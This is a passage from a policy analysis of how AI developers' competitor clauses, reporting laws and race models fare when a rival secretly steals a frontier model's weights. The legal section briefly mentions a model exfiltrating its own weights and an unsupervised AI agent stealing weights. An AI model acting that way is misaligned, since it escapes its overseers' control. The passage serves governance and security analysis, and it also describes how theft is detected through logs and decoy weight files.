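| Government intelligence | Possibly that Beta has the copy and is running it | The agency and anyone it tells |
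| Disclosure by the victim | Whatever Alpha knows and is willing to share | Anyone Alpha tells |

### Releases and benchmark scores

The best-measured gap at the frontier is between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares them on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. The difference was 8 points on the index, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and around 7 points.

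The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, using outside data.

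These figures are rough. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months could be closer to eight. The gap also depends on the task. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

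Even a perfect measurement would not cover unreleased models, because it compares release dates. Suppose a closed model comes out in June and an open-weight model matches it in October. The measured gap is four months. But if the first developer finished its model in February, and the second finished in July and spent three months preparing the release, the real gap was five months. By October, either developer may also have a much better unreleased model. Amodei's estimates of the gaps have the same weakness, unless he knows more about his rivals' unreleased models than he can say.

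If Beta runs Alpha's stolen model only in private, Beta's public models and their scores stay months behind. Even with an accurate measurement of that gap, Gamma would wrongly conclude that Beta has no access to a stronger model.

Beta's scores might jump if it used the copy to improve its public models, but they would also jump if it had made a breakthrough of its own or bought many more chips. A sudden improvement is therefore a reason to ask questions, but only weak evidence that Beta used the copy.

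Gamma would learn far more from testing if Beta released the copy. Because anyone can download Kimi K3, the two governments' testers were able to establish both how capable it was and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI has to confirm both kinds of fact before it relaxes its own safeguards because of a rival.

### Estimates of computing power

Outsiders often estimate how much computation a developer used to train a model. The usual formula is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data.

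Developers don't always publish N or D. The developer of GLM-4, a Chinese model from 2024, said it trained the model on ten trillion tokens, but Epoch AI found no official parameter count. Epoch used someone else's speculative guess of 200 billion, which seemed plausible. That gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the model were half that size, the estimate would be double the true figure.

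A more accurate estimate wouldn't reveal a theft, since a thief doesn't have to train the model. If Gamma calculated that Beta had never had enough chips to train a model like Alpha's, it might even wrongly conclude that Beta couldn't have one.

Information about Beta's chips is more useful once Gamma suspects a theft, because it shows how heavily Beta could use a copy. Light use would be hard to notice from outside. If Beta already serves its own models to customers, a copy used by a few dozen researchers would add very little to its use of chips and electricity.

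### What Alpha can detect

Alpha has the best chance of discovering the theft itself, because the thief has to access Alpha's weights. Access logs record which accounts opened a file and when, and network records may show an unusually large transfer. Both are more useful for catching an outsider than an employee whose job includes moving the weights, because the employee's theft may look like ordinary work.

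Alpha could also keep a decoy, a worthless file that looks like valuable model weights and that no employee has reason to open. If someone copies it, Alpha learns that an intruder is looking for weights, but not whether the intruder also found the real ones. An untouched decoy is only weak evidence that nobody has found the real weights.

Good detection helps Alpha suspect or confirm a theft, but it mostly covers what happened on Alpha's own computers. The logs may show that the weights left, but not who has them now, whether that person can run the model, or what safeguards they use. Knowing that the weights left might be enough to end Anthropic's duty to wait, but not for OpenAI to use its exception for reckless rivals.

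None of this helps Gamma unless Alpha shares it.

### What governments may know

An intelligence agency could learn of the theft before Alpha does, for example from an informant at Beta or from intercepted messages. Such an agency is also the only likely source of evidence about what Beta does with the copy in private.

The agency may have good reasons not to warn Gamma. A warning could expose the informant, particularly if Gamma then changed its behaviour in public. The agency would be more likely to warn Alpha, so that Alpha could fix the security flaw, and might ask it to tell nobody else. If Gamma were based in another country, it would be even less likely to hear about the theft. And if Beta stole the model with its own government's help, that government would know about the theft and would help to hide it.

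Even if an agency did brief Gamma, it would probably give its conclusion without the evidence. Gamma would have to decide whether a government's word counts as rigorous confirmation. It should also consider that the government might have its own reasons for wanting Gamma to move faster, such as staying ahead of another country.

### Distillation, the nearest documented case

As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed. The closest documented case is distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission.

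Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three campaigns focused on Claude's strongest skills, such as coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

Anthropic attributed each campaign to a particular company with "high confidence", based on IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public product plans.

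That is strong evidence if Anthropic described it accurately, but outsiders can't check because the company didn't publish the underlying records. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion. It supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued that the campaigns made those restrictions look less effective than they were, because people mistook copied capabilities for Chinese innovation. That argument may well be right, but Anthropic's interest is a reason to want independent confirmation.

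Anthropic gave no start dates for the campaigns, so outsiders can't tell how long they ran before it disclosed them. But it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

The campaigns were much easier to detect than a theft of weights would be, because they needed a great many exchanges, all through a service that Anthropic could monitor. A thief needs to copy the weights only once and can then run the model without contacting Alpha again.

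A stolen copy is as good as the original at everything from the first day. A distilled model is an imitation that the rival still has to train, and Anthropic says that doing this at scale requires advanced chips. The imitation is likely to be good at whatever the rival asked the original about and weaker elsewhere, which The Decoder raises as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest cyberattacks.

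A developer can stop distillation by closing accounts, and outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. While Alpha delays a release because it has promised to wait, outsiders therefore can't distil the model, but they could still steal it.

The episode is mildly encouraging about disclosure. Anthropic published its findings and said it was sharing technical signs of the attacks with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. But Anthropic had more to gain from disclosure than Alpha would. Other developers could use the information to spot the same rivals on their own services, and the story supported Anthropic's views on export controls. A company that disclosed the theft of its weights would be admitting that its security had failed.

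### When the law requires a report

Two American state laws and a European code of practice cover the theft of model weights, but only the European code clearly covers a theft that has hurt nobody.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a theft that causes no injury? | Generally not | Generally not | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | Five days after the developer becomes aware |
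| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What other developers might see | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2028 | Nothing that the code guarantees |

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Beta's secret copy hasn't injured anyone, so Alpha has nothing to report. The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they already count as critical safety incidents. If Beta seemed about to use the model in an attack, Alpha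 could argue that it had no duty to warn anyone until somebody was hurt.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same condition about death or injury. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would not cover a theft in 2026 even if that condition were met.

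Both laws also cover harm from a catastrophic risk, which can mean over $1 billion in lost or damaged property, including intangible property, from a single incident in which an AI model commits theft or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A human thief wouldn't meet this definition. If an unsupervised AI agent stole Alpha's weights and they were worth that much, Alpha might have to report the theft in both states even if nobody was injured, though a lawyer could argue that Alpha hasn't lost property it still has.

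Both states considered broader rules. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". An earlier text from the New York State Senate covered theft of weights whenever it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The theft of a model that could help people build weapons would probably have met that test.

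California and New York could have kept the injury condition for mere access to a computer system and dropped it for copying a frontier model's weights. The narrower rule makes some sense for unauthorised access, which is common, because regulators don't want to read about every minor breach. The case for leaving out copying is weak, because copying ought to be rare and nobody can undo it.

Europe's rule is stricter. Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI, promise to report serious incidents. These include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the code defines as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. The code sets separate deadlines for reporting deaths and serious harm to health, which suggests that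 developers must report a breach even if nobody is hurt.

There is some legal doubt about whether the theft of model weights is in itself a serious incident. The code uses the AI Act's definitions where a term's meaning is in dispute, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. It doesn't mention model weights, so a developer might argue that a theft with no such result doesn't count. But the code's five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights would make little sense if developers could always wait for such harm to occur.

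The European code may cover some suspected thefts. Developers must report if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved in a breach, although it is unclear whether this includes cases where the breach itself is only suspected. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a developer with incomplete information reports what it knows and records what is missing. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident.

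Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The code also lets providers delay reports in "exceptional circumstances". It doesn't define these, but they might include a government request for secrecy.

### Whether a report reaches rival developers

If Alpha has signed the European code, it has to report a confirmed theft to the AI Office. But the code's rules on incident reports include no step for warning other developers, so Gamma still doesn't know about the theft.

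The American laws wouldn't help Gamma much even if somebody had been injured. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. State officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may also share the reports it receives with other government bodies.

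Both states will produce anonymized yearly summaries of incidents, but these will come too late for a competitor clause. If California reviewed a theft in February 2027, the theft might not appear in a summary until January 2028, when a lead of a few months would have disappeared. The summary must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, which might well exclude the details Gamma needed.

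New York could improve on this. Wiley notes that the new office may write rules for additional reporting or publication, including information after a critical safety incident. The office could require developers to warn one another about incidents, though it might struggle to extend such a rule to thefts that the law doesn't treat as critical.

The thief may have no reporting duties. Both states define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so an organisation that has only a stolen one might not qualify. The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses raise the same difficulty, because it is unclear whether a thief "builds" or "develops" a model. If Beta also trains its own frontier models, it qualifies as a developer, but it is unlikely to describe the stolen one in its reports.

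Gamma's best option may be to ask Alpha directly whether anyone has taken its weights. California and New York prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither state limits the rule to public statements, so it could plausibly apply to Alpha's reply to Gamma.

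Alpha could lawfully say no while it knew nothing about the theft, because both laws protect reasonable statements made in good faith. Giving the same answer after confirming the theft would be a legal risk, so Alpha might refuse to reply. A refusal wouldn't prove there had been a theft, since Alpha might refuse all such questions on principle. It would be stronger evidence if Alpha had answered the same question every month until then.

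## The clauses compared when a theft stays hidden

In the table's scenario, Beta has copied a dangerous model from Alpha and runs it in private without safeguards. Outsiders can rarely detect a secret copy, so most competitor clauses lead to the same conduct in all three stages. The table lists OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals twice because the victim of a theft can confirm facts that a bystander can't.

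| Clause | Role of the developer that has it | Stage 1: only Beta knows | Stage 2: Alpha suspects | Stage 3: Alpha is sure and tells no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Gamma | Assists Alpha, if Alpha qualifies | Same | Same |
| Anthropic's emergency clause (2023, lapsed) | Alpha | Restrictions stay | Restrictions stay | Restrictions probably stay |
| Anthropic's footnote (2024, lapsed) | Alpha | Safeguards stay | Could argue for weaker ones | Could weaken them |
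| Anthropic's wait while in the lead | Alpha | Keeps waiting | Probably keeps waiting | May stop waiting |
| Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals | Gamma | Matches Alpha | Same | Same |
| OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals | Gamma | Safeguards stay | Same | Same |
| OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals | Alpha | Safeguards stay | Safeguards stay | Could weaken them, with a public notice |
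| Google DeepMind's comparison of security | Gamma | May rely on Alpha's failed security | Same | Same |
| Meta's risk ratings | Alpha | No change | Rating may rise | Rating probably rises |

Gamma learns nothing new at any stage, so its conduct never changes. Clauses that require confirmation stay inactive, and the safeguards remain in place. If a clause depends on what a developer believes about its rivals, the developer acts on a false belief. Anthropic waits because it wrongly believes it still has a lead, and OpenAI sends its researchers to a company whose systems a thief can access.

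When Alpha discovers the theft, its duties mostly get looser. Under Anthropic's current policy it may stop waiting, and under OpenAI's it may weaken its safeguards. Meta's policy is an exception because a theft counts as evidence about how dangerous the developer's own model is, whereas the Anthropic and OpenAI triggers depend on what a rival now has.

### How much silence reveals

Alpha has to decide what to do before it has proof either way. It learns little from seeing nothing unusual, as a simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows.

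Suppose Alpha starts with a 10% chance that Beta has its weights. A thief shows no sign of the theft with probability 0.8, because it tries to stay quiet but may release something suspiciously good. An honest rival shows nothing with probability 0.95, since honest companies sometimes make sudden breakthroughs too. If Alpha sees nothing, Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new chance of theft of

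(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.080 / 0.935, or about 8.6%.

Beta's silence has lowered the chance of a theft by less than one and a half percentage points. A suspicious release would have raised it much more, to 0.020 / 0.065, or about 31%, but an honest breakthrough would still have been the more likely explanation.

The result depends on how often a thief shows nothing compared with an honest rival. If both show nothing 95% of the time, silence is not evidence either way, and the chance of theft stays at 10%. If the thief shows nothing 99% of the time, silence raises the chance slightly, to 10.4%. A disciplined thief may well be quieter than an innocent company with products to promote.

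A year without any sign of theft is weaker evidence against it than twelve separate tests would be, because the months aren't independent. Twelve separate tests, each with the original odds, would reduce the chance of theft from 10% to 1.4%. But if Beta decided at the start never to let the copy influence its products, no sign will appear in any month, and Alpha learns little more from a year than from a month.

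### When a delay still pays

Suppose a month's delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if no theft has occurred, because Alpha uses the time for safety work. If a theft has occurred, the delay adds 2 points, because a reckless Beta gains a month on the more careful Alpha. With a chance of theft p, the expected change in risk is −1 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, or 3p − 1 points. Delay therefore reduces expected risk when p is below one third.

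When Alpha sees an 8.6% chance that Beta has the copy, a month's delay cuts the expected risk by about 0.74 points. Alpha is therefore right to wait in stage 1, given what it knows, even though Beta does have the copy and each month of waiting raises the risk. After a suspicious release, Alpha's estimate is 31%, and waiting is still just worthwhile. If Alpha had started with an estimate of 40% and then seen nothing suspicious, its estimate would be 36%, and waiting would be slightly harmful.

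If a month's delay removes b points of risk without a theft and adds c points with one, it lowers expected risk when p is below b / (b + c). That limit is two thirds if b is 1 and c is 0.5, and one sixth if b is 1 and c is 5. When p is 8.6%, Alpha should stop waiting only if a delay adds more than ten times as much risk after a theft as it removes without one. If Beta has so few chips that a delay reduces risk even after a theft, Alpha should wait at any value of p.

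This reveals a problem with the word "believe" in Anthropic's clause. Suppose theft is the only threat to Anthropic's lead, and the company counts as believing it has a lead whenever a lead is more likely than not. Its duty to wait then ends when the chance of theft passes 50%. With the first set of numbers, Anthropic would have to keep waiting when the chance of theft is between 33% and 50%, even though waiting increases the expected risk. With c at 0.5, the duty would still end at 50%, although waiting would reduce the expected risk until the chance of theft reached 67%. The 50% cutoff is best only if b and c are equal.

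A developer considering lowering its safeguards needs a different threshold. Suppose lowering them adds 10 points of risk if no rival has an unguarded model, and removes 1 point if one does, perhaps because defenders get better tools. Lowering them then reduces expected risk only if the chance that such a rival exists is above 10/11, or about 91%. OpenAI is therefore sensible to insist on rigorous confirmation before it relaxes its safeguards, but that standard would be a poor one for ending a delay.

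The calculation treats every month of safety work as equally valuable, although the first probably achieves more than the twelfth. It leaves out the other rivals that catch up while Alpha waits, and the chance that someone will steal the weights during the delay. It also treats the risk as fixed, when much of it depends on what Alpha does with the time. In his November essay, Amodei similarly rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

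The model is still useful for working out when an investigation is most valuable. If Alpha could find out for certain whether there had been a theft, it would wait only if there hadn't. At an 8.6% chance of theft, this would raise the expected cut in risk from 0.74 to 0.91 points, a gain of 0.17 points for each month of delay. At a 36% chance, Alpha wouldn't wait without an investigation, so the gain is 0.64 points. Alpha should therefore investigate hardest when its suspicion is close to the break-even point.

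### Reasons to ignore a theft or exaggerate one

Alpha may not want to look for a theft, because a confirmed one would embarrass it, frighten its customers and possibly its shareholders, and in some places start a legal deadline for reporting it. Alpha would have these reasons even without a competitor clause.

A developer may also decide not to guard against thefts it considers low-risk. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, partly because it judged that the few employees who could steal a model wouldn't significantly change the level of risk. That may have been right about the direct danger from a stolen model, but since February 2026 a theft can also end the lead on which Anthropic's duty to wait depends. An insider's theft can end that lead as completely as a foreign hacker's, and it's harder to detect.

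The wait clause gives Alpha a reason to find a theft, or to imagine one. A company tired of waiting only has to stop believing that it is ahead, and it can do this in private without harming its reputation. Managers might ask three security teams to estimate the probability of a theft, receive 15%, 25% and 55%, and persuade themselves that the third team was the most thorough because its estimate lets them stop waiting.

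Anthropic has some protection against this. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one possible recipient is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had properly recorded its loss of belief without asking whether the belief was reasonable.

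Having to announce a theft makes Alpha more likely to ignore it and less likely to exaggerate it. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment therefore discourages exaggeration, while Anthropic can end a delay without an announcement.

Beta has reasons to hide the theft, such as avoiding lawsuits and sanctions and keeping its access to Alpha's systems. Alpha's public promise to wait gives it another. If Alpha will wait up to four months while it thinks it leads, Beta can have up to four months with a model as good as any in the world, but an announcement would end that period at once. Even a rival that has stolen nothing has a weaker version of this incentive, since it can prolong Alpha's delay by appearing less advanced than it is.

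### How one disclosure could loosen other developers' safeguards

Disclosure could set off a chain of reactions between developers' clauses, even though it seems the obvious way to solve these problems. Suppose Alpha confirms the theft and gives Gamma all its evidence. Gamma has a clause like OpenAI's and decides that the clause's conditions are met. It announces an adjustment without naming Beta, and its public model goes from blocking 99% of dangerous requests to blocking 80%.

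A fourth developer, Delta, has the same kind of clause and doesn't know about Beta. It sees only that Gamma now offers a powerful model with weaker safeguards than Delta has promised, so it drops to 85%. Customers now have access to two models with weaker safeguards because of a third that none of them could use. If Delta had instead promised to match careful rivals, as Anthropic has, it might conclude that Gamma was no longer careful and that the promise had lapsed.

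OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far the chain can go. Delta must stay above Gamma's 80%, and a fifth developer that copied Delta would need to stay above 85%. But the requirement hardly limits Gamma's first step, because Beta has no safeguards. The whole chain therefore depends on how strictly Gamma applies the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise.

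After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raised a similar concern, that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments "without adequate countermeasures". But it also said that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company wouldn't follow in practice. Anthropic published its reasons, which other companies could examine and reject, whereas Delta would see Gamma's weaker safeguards without knowing why Gamma had changed them.

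A responsible Alpha could reasonably take this chain into account. Suppose telling Gamma about the theft would cut risk by 3 points, because Gamma would look for the same flaw in its own security. Suppose also that risk would rise by 5 points if Gamma responded by lowering its safeguards. Disclosure lowers risk on balance if the chance that Gamma lowers its safeguards is below 60%.

Alpha could improve those odds by telling Gamma how the thief got in but withholding evidence about how Beta runs the copy. Gamma could then fix its own systems and get most of the security benefit, but it couldn't rigorously confirm that Beta had a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The drawback is that Gamma would also lack the evidence to justify acting for a good reason, such as giving hospitals better defensive tools.

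### Race models and the danger of knowing more

Some game theory supports the idea that companies may be safer knowing less about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that teams racing to build the first powerful AI can take greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

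A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at an enmity of 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. For two teams, what each team knows determines how much safety it chooses:

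- If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses s = μ / 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead in capability.

In each case s can't go above 1. The authors' formulas then give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
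|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Total ignorance is always safest in this model. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, as in the last row, but it is worse when skill matters more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the other is weak too. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close in capability, even if both are strong.

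The best-scoring team always wins in this model, with no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add some. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, the chance that team 1 wins is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A team with an advantage of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m is 1, and 95% of the time if m is 6.

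Luck changes the result considerably. When everyone's capabilities are published, teams that learn they are far apart feel less pressure, while teams that learn they are close cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small advantages are very decisive. In their main numerical example, the switch from safer to more dangerous occurs at an m of about 6.

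They illustrate this with historical cases. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. But in the 1950s Soviet leaders also boasted about missiles they didn't have. The United States couldn't check, believed it was behind, and built up rapidly. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles to its own 40.

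The authors chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. The missile case is still a useful warning about stage 2, because a rumour that Beta has caught up might push other developers to hurry, and they couldn't easily find out that it was false.

### When only the thief is informed

Neither model covers a hidden theft, because in both the teams are equally well informed. Emery-Xu and colleagues give effective espionage as a reason why everyone might know everything. After a hidden theft, however, Beta knows that it is level with Alpha, while Alpha thinks Beta is far behind.

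Their model can represent this situation with the values from their example, an m of 6 and an enmity of 0.9. Alpha and Beta have equal capability, but Alpha believes its lead is large enough to choose complete safety. Beta knows this and doesn't need to give up much safety to beat Alpha. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.8, and the chance of disaster is about 15%. If Alpha learned the truth, both would know they were equal, and each would choose a safety level of only 0.37. The chance of disaster would then be 63%.

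These percentages aren't forecasts, but they show that the original result can still hold, and even become stronger, when only one side is informed. Alpha stays careful because it doesn't know about the theft, and this lets Beta be fairly careful too. On this view, a wait clause that relies on a false belief may do some good.

The conclusion depends on the doubtful assumption that Beta would take precautions if it felt less pressure. In the scenario, Beta has stripped out the safeguards and may not care about safety. If Beta's safety level is 0 whatever Alpha does, disaster is almost certain while Alpha doesn't know about the theft. Telling Alpha lowers the chance of disaster only to about 95%, because Alpha's best option is to cut most of its own precautions for a slim chance of winning.

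The models also let Alpha respond only by changing its level of safety. A real company that discovered a theft could shut the thief out, warn its government or ask Gamma for help. A government could seize Beta's computers or cut off its supply of chips. Neither model includes these responses, which are the main reasons to want a theft discovered.

In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions matter, which is more realistic when a thief is already running a dangerous model. With no information and an enmity of 0.9, if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, both sides choose only 55% as much safety as before, unless they would have chosen complete safety anyway. Each side benefits less from its own precautions because the other's carelessness can still cause a disaster.

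A newer model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), deals directly with hidden capabilities, though not with theft. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. A firm that races moves at speed 1. If either firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good.

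Firms that care only about profit may still slow down together in this model. Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the safety limit. Each firm's own progress increases its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress reduces it at a lower rate β. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant once capability is ahead of safety. Keeping pace with safety then pays both firms at least as well as racing if that risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With g at 0.5 and α − β at 4% a year, a 2% annual risk is enough. But racing can be an equilibrium at that risk, because neither firm wants to slow down alone.

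Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment. This makes cooperation harder, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If both are supposed to move at half speed and one secretly races for six months, it gains a lead equal to three months' progress at full speed. They conclude that transparency about internal capabilities is important. This seems to contradict the earlier models, but in those models each team chooses its safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can observe and punish each other over time, so information helps them enforce restraint.

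A hidden theft is worse for cooperation than this delay. Beta gains all of Alpha's lead at once, and if it never releases the copy, the hidden period never ends. Beta's copy may also be dangerous before anyone deploys it, whereas in the model hidden capability creates no risk until deployment. The possibility of an undetected theft could also discourage other developers from promising to wait, even if no theft has taken place.

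*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, finds that when the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the one behind isn't very capable, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Stealing weights is a very quick way to catch up, so it might make a cautious Beta dangerous.

In the other study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier behaviour. This mildly supports the worry about chains between clauses. But the players had no boards, regulators or written policies to restrain them, and if Alpha learns of the theft, it has lost its lead but has not fallen behind.

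### Changing the wording of the triggers

A developer cannot learn of a theft that has left no evidence, however a clause is worded, so better drafting can do little in stage 1 except limit the harm from a mistake. It can do more once somebody suspects or knows about the theft.

The easiest improvement is to replace "develop" and "building" with a phrase such as "can run, however it obtained the model". The clauses would then clearly cover thieves, including an intelligence agency that has never trained a model. But Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals would need an exception so that one thief couldn't end it.

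Stating a probability threshold would help most in stage 2. With the numbers used earlier, Alpha would wait until it estimated a greater than one-third chance that somebody else could run a comparable model. It would keep waiting at 8.6% and stop at 40%, whereas the present wording leaves the 40% case open to argument. The threshold would have to differ between clauses, since a developer should need far stronger evidence to lower its safeguards than to end a delay.

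A number can also give a false sense of precision. Nobody can check a single estimate of 32% against what happened, and a company that wants to proceed can easily raise it to 35%. A stated probability is therefore of limited use unless someone outside the company makes or approves it.

Anthropic already has parts of such a system. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But these reviews come after the event, and a judge of a competitor clause would have to be available within days. Since July, a report need only cover the period up to 30 days before publication. Reports can be up to six months apart, so a theft that Anthropic confirmed just after that cut-off might not appear in one for about seven months.

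In stage 1 an outside judge would know no more than Alpha, unless it had also found something odd at Beta. In stage 2 it could examine the access logs and reject an exaggerated estimate. In stage 3 it would know about the theft and could tell Gamma, if its contract allowed this. It might tell Gamma only whether the condition in its clause held, and keep the evidence secret. Gamma would have to trust the judge completely, and if the judge worked for several developers, its files would be an attractive target for thieves.

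Checking a claim of theft before a delay ends would discourage exaggeration, but waiting adds risk if the theft is real. In the earlier example, that risk grows by 2 points a month, so a 30-day check would add 2 points and a seven-day check about half a point. A short check seems reasonable, but a long one would be worthwhile only if more than two thirds of such claims turned out to be wrong.

Policies could also separate disclosure of a theft from permission to relax safeguards. Alpha would have to tell other developers about a confirmed theft within a few days, and they would agree not to use the theft as a reason to weaken their safeguards unless an outside judge found that doing so would reduce overall risk. This would stop the chain at Gamma while still allowing Gamma to help defenders. It would require an agreement between developers, since Alpha can't make Gamma change its policy.

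A more radical remedy is to drop the comparison with competitors and rely on the shared capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI says becomes harder as models improve. Under such a rule, Beta's theft would not change what Alpha or Gamma must do at any stage.

Developers would still need a good measure of capability. According to InfoCom, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests, but its chief scientist accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without appearing to approach the threshold.

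Fixed thresholds would also bring back the problem that competitor clauses were meant to solve. Even with proof of the theft, Alpha would have to keep working on its safeguards while Beta used the stolen model, and the only remedy would be for a government to stop Beta.
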